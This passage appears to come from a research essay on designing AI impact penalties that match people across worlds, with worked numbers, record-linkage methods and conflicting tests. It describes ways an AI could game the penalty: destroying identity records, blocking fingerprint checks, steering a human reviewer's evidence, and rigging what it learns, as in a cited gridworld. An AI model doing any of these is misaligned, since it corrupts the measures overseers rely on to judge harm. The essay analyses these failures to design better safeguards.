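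The search should also cover any AI systems the AI might build, because researchers have shown that a penalty that measures only the AI's own power can miss power held by an agent it creates.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

In the table, the program has all the relevant facts. In practice, it will sometimes lack the information to tell who is who, and the AI may be able to influence its confidence in a match. In the earlier example, the baseline has three people, A, B and C, and person Y in the actual world may be either B or C. The total loss is 0.6 if Y is B and 0.9 if Y is C.

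Suppose the rule picks whichever pairing gives the lowest penalty. If the records show that Y is C, the penalty is 0.9. If the AI destroys those records, both pairings become possible and the penalty drops to 0.6. With β = 2, destroying the records increases the AI's reward by 0.6. In general, each additional pairing that the program considers possible can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the AI has a reason to create doubt about who is who.

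Using probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the program gives a 70% chance that Y is B, the penalty is 0.69. An AI that expects a fingerprint check to show that Y is C has a reason to prevent the check, because that result would raise the penalty to 0.9.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, found this behavior in AIs that learn their goal while pursuing it. In their gridworld, an AI is supposed to ask a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Each step subtracts 0.1. Until it asks, the AI gives both careers equal weight. In one version, the AI knows that both parents will say "doctor". It learns to become a banker without asking, because half of 10 is more than 1. It scores 4.9 by its own reward function, but −0.1 by the one the parents would have given it.

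They call a learning process *riggable* if the AI's actions can shift what it learns, on average, in a direction the AI prefers. The process is *uninfluenceable* if what the AI learns depends only on facts about the environment. Their example of a riggable instruction is "maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour", since the AI can write in the envelope itself. They fix this by using whatever would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write its own message, but this no longer changes its goal. Nobody seems to have applied this work to matching people, but a matching rule is also part of the standard the program uses to score the AI, and the same fix is available.

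### Three ways to settle a doubtful match

**The designer should fix the rules for pairing people before the AI acts.** The program can't know in advance who Y will turn out to be, but the designer can fix the list of people, the features that identify them, and how the program will weigh the evidence. The records should be kept where the AI can't reach them. When those records are complete, this method doesn't make the AI less useful, because the penalty equals the true loss.

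The drawback appears in cases the designer didn't foresee. A program with no rule for uploads will penalize the AI for what happens to Ana's body and stop it from helping with an operation she wants, as fixed labels do in test 9. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback in their own fix, which requires people to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

**Using the least favourable reasonable pairing** gives 0.9 for Y. Extra doubt can then only raise the penalty or leave it unchanged, so the AI has a reason to keep good records and let people check fingerprints. But this rule also penalises the AI for doubts it didn't cause. The 0.9 is 0.21 higher than the probability-weighted 0.69, which lowers the AI's reward by 0.42 points, and a useful plan may not be worth that much. The reduction is far larger if one of the reasonable pairings implies a death, because the penalty then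 includes the full charge L.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calculated how wide the range can be when we know only how many people do well in each world. Suppose each person either has work or doesn't. Let p₀ be the share with work in the baseline, and p₁ the share in the actual world. The share of people who lose their work is then at least

max(p₀ − p₁, 0)

and at most

min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

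The lower figure comes from the most favourable pairing and the upper one from the least favourable. If half the town has work in each world, the share lies between 0 and 0.5, as in the earlier example with a survival rate of 0.5. An AI penalised according to the upper figure would probably do nothing.

More information about people narrows the range. Suppose the town has a north and a south of equal size, and the program has a record of which half each person lived in at the branch point. Suppose also that the share with work falls from 90% to 50% in the north and rises from 10% to 50% in the south. Applying the formulas to each half separately shows that between 40% and 50% of people in the north lost their work, and at most 10% in the south, so between 20% and 30% of the whole town did. The least favourable pairing now gives a penalty of 0.3 per person instead of 0.5, and the most favourable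 one gives 0.2 instead of 0.

Kallus found a similar effect in data on job counseling for unemployed people in France. Moving people from a private to a public provider would slightly increase employment on average. The data were consistent with this change harming nobody until Kallus included information about people's backgrounds. That raised the lower bound on the share of people harmed above zero, which means the change would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found.

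The designer also has to decide which pairings are reasonable. A cut-off like the 5% suggested for theories of identity would exclude pairings that people's fingerprints rule out.

**A person can review doubtful cases.** Organizations that merge databases already do this when two records may belong to the same individual. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains the classic rule, which Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969. The rule scores each pair of records. Pairs above an upper threshold count as matches, pairs below a lower threshold count as non-matches, and a clerk reviews the rest. For given error rates, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to the clerk.

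Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, offer a useful way to find the doubtful cases. For each record, they calculate the effective number of plausible matches, which is

exp(−Σ p · ln p)

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible matches, given that there is one. For Y, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is about 1.8. It would be 2 if B and C were equally likely, and about 1.06 if one of them had a probability of 99%. A designer could have people review every case above 1.5, say.

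Review takes a lot of work. Lam and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 historical records, which gave 478,307 possible pairs, and used samples of those pairs to estimate what share were true matches. When reviewers saw 23% of the pairs, the estimate was off by 4.2 percentage points on average, and when they saw 7%, it was off by 9.3. The extra error was mostly in pairs with middling scores, where matches and non-matches are mixed together. Even the smaller sample contained about 34,000 pairs. If we assume five minutes per pair, one person would need more than 2,800 hours to review them. The simulation also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, but Lam and colleagues expect real reviewers to make more mistakes on ambiguous records, which are the ones they would be asked about.

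An AI that compares thousands of plans can't wait for a person to review each one. Often it doesn't need to, because the choice of pairing wouldn't change its decision. With β = 2, the two pairings for Y subtract 1.2 and 1.8 points of reward, so the choice matters only for plans that earn between 1.2 and 1.8 points before the penalty. Plans that earn more are worthwhile under both pairings, and plans that earn less are worthwhile under neither. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the AI should ask for feedback, and a large gap between pairings could serve the same purpose.

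A more serious problem is that the AI may influence the reviewer. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. For example, the AI partly determines the answer if it chooses which photographs of Y the reviewer sees. The reviewer should work from records that the AI didn't select, and an unanswered question should count as the pairing least favourable to the AI, so that it gains nothing by delaying the review.

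I would fix as much of the matching as possible before the AI acts, use the least favourable reasonable pairing for the rest, and ask a person only when the answer would change the decision. The AI will then turn down some useful plans where records are poor, but better records can reduce how many.

### Tests that conflict

Some of the failures in the table have no repair within the design, because passing one test means failing another.

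A rule that uses only similarity can't reliably pass both test 6 and test 9. Suppose the stranger who replaces Ana is a perfect imitation, with the same memories and character as her upload. If the rule compares only memories and character, the stranger and the upload are equally far from the baseline Ana, so any cut-off accepts both or rejects both. If it accepts both, killing Ana and replacing her incurs no penalty. If it rejects both, the operation Ana asked for incurs a penalty of L. Comparing bodies as well makes things worse. The stranger has a living human body and the upload doesn't, so the stranger is now the closer match, and some cut-offs accept the stranger but reject the upload. The two differ in their history, which only a descent rule takes into account.

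Test 2 can also conflict with test 6 if the reviewer makes it too strong. The penalty should change when people are exchanged, but not when they are only renumbered. If the reviewer requires the penalty to stay the same even when Ana and a stranger trade places, histories included, only an anonymous measure can pass, and no anonymous measure can add a penalty for the replacement.

Tests 8 and 9 conflict over timing. The penalty reduction for deleting a recent copy doesn't apply to Ana's original body. If that rule has no exceptions, a consented upload receives a penalty of L when the surgeons scan the brain before destroying it. An exception for people who gave independent consent could limit the penalty to the expected loss, which was 0.4 · L in the earlier example. This passes test 9 and still gives the AI no reduction for copying and killing people who never agreed.

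If a designer can't satisfy every test, test 9 is the safest to give up. A penalty that fails it stops the AI from carrying out uploads, but Ana can still ask human doctors to upload her. A penalty that fails test 6 lets the AI kill her without being penalized. Designers who accept a biological theory of identity will want to drop test 9 anyway.
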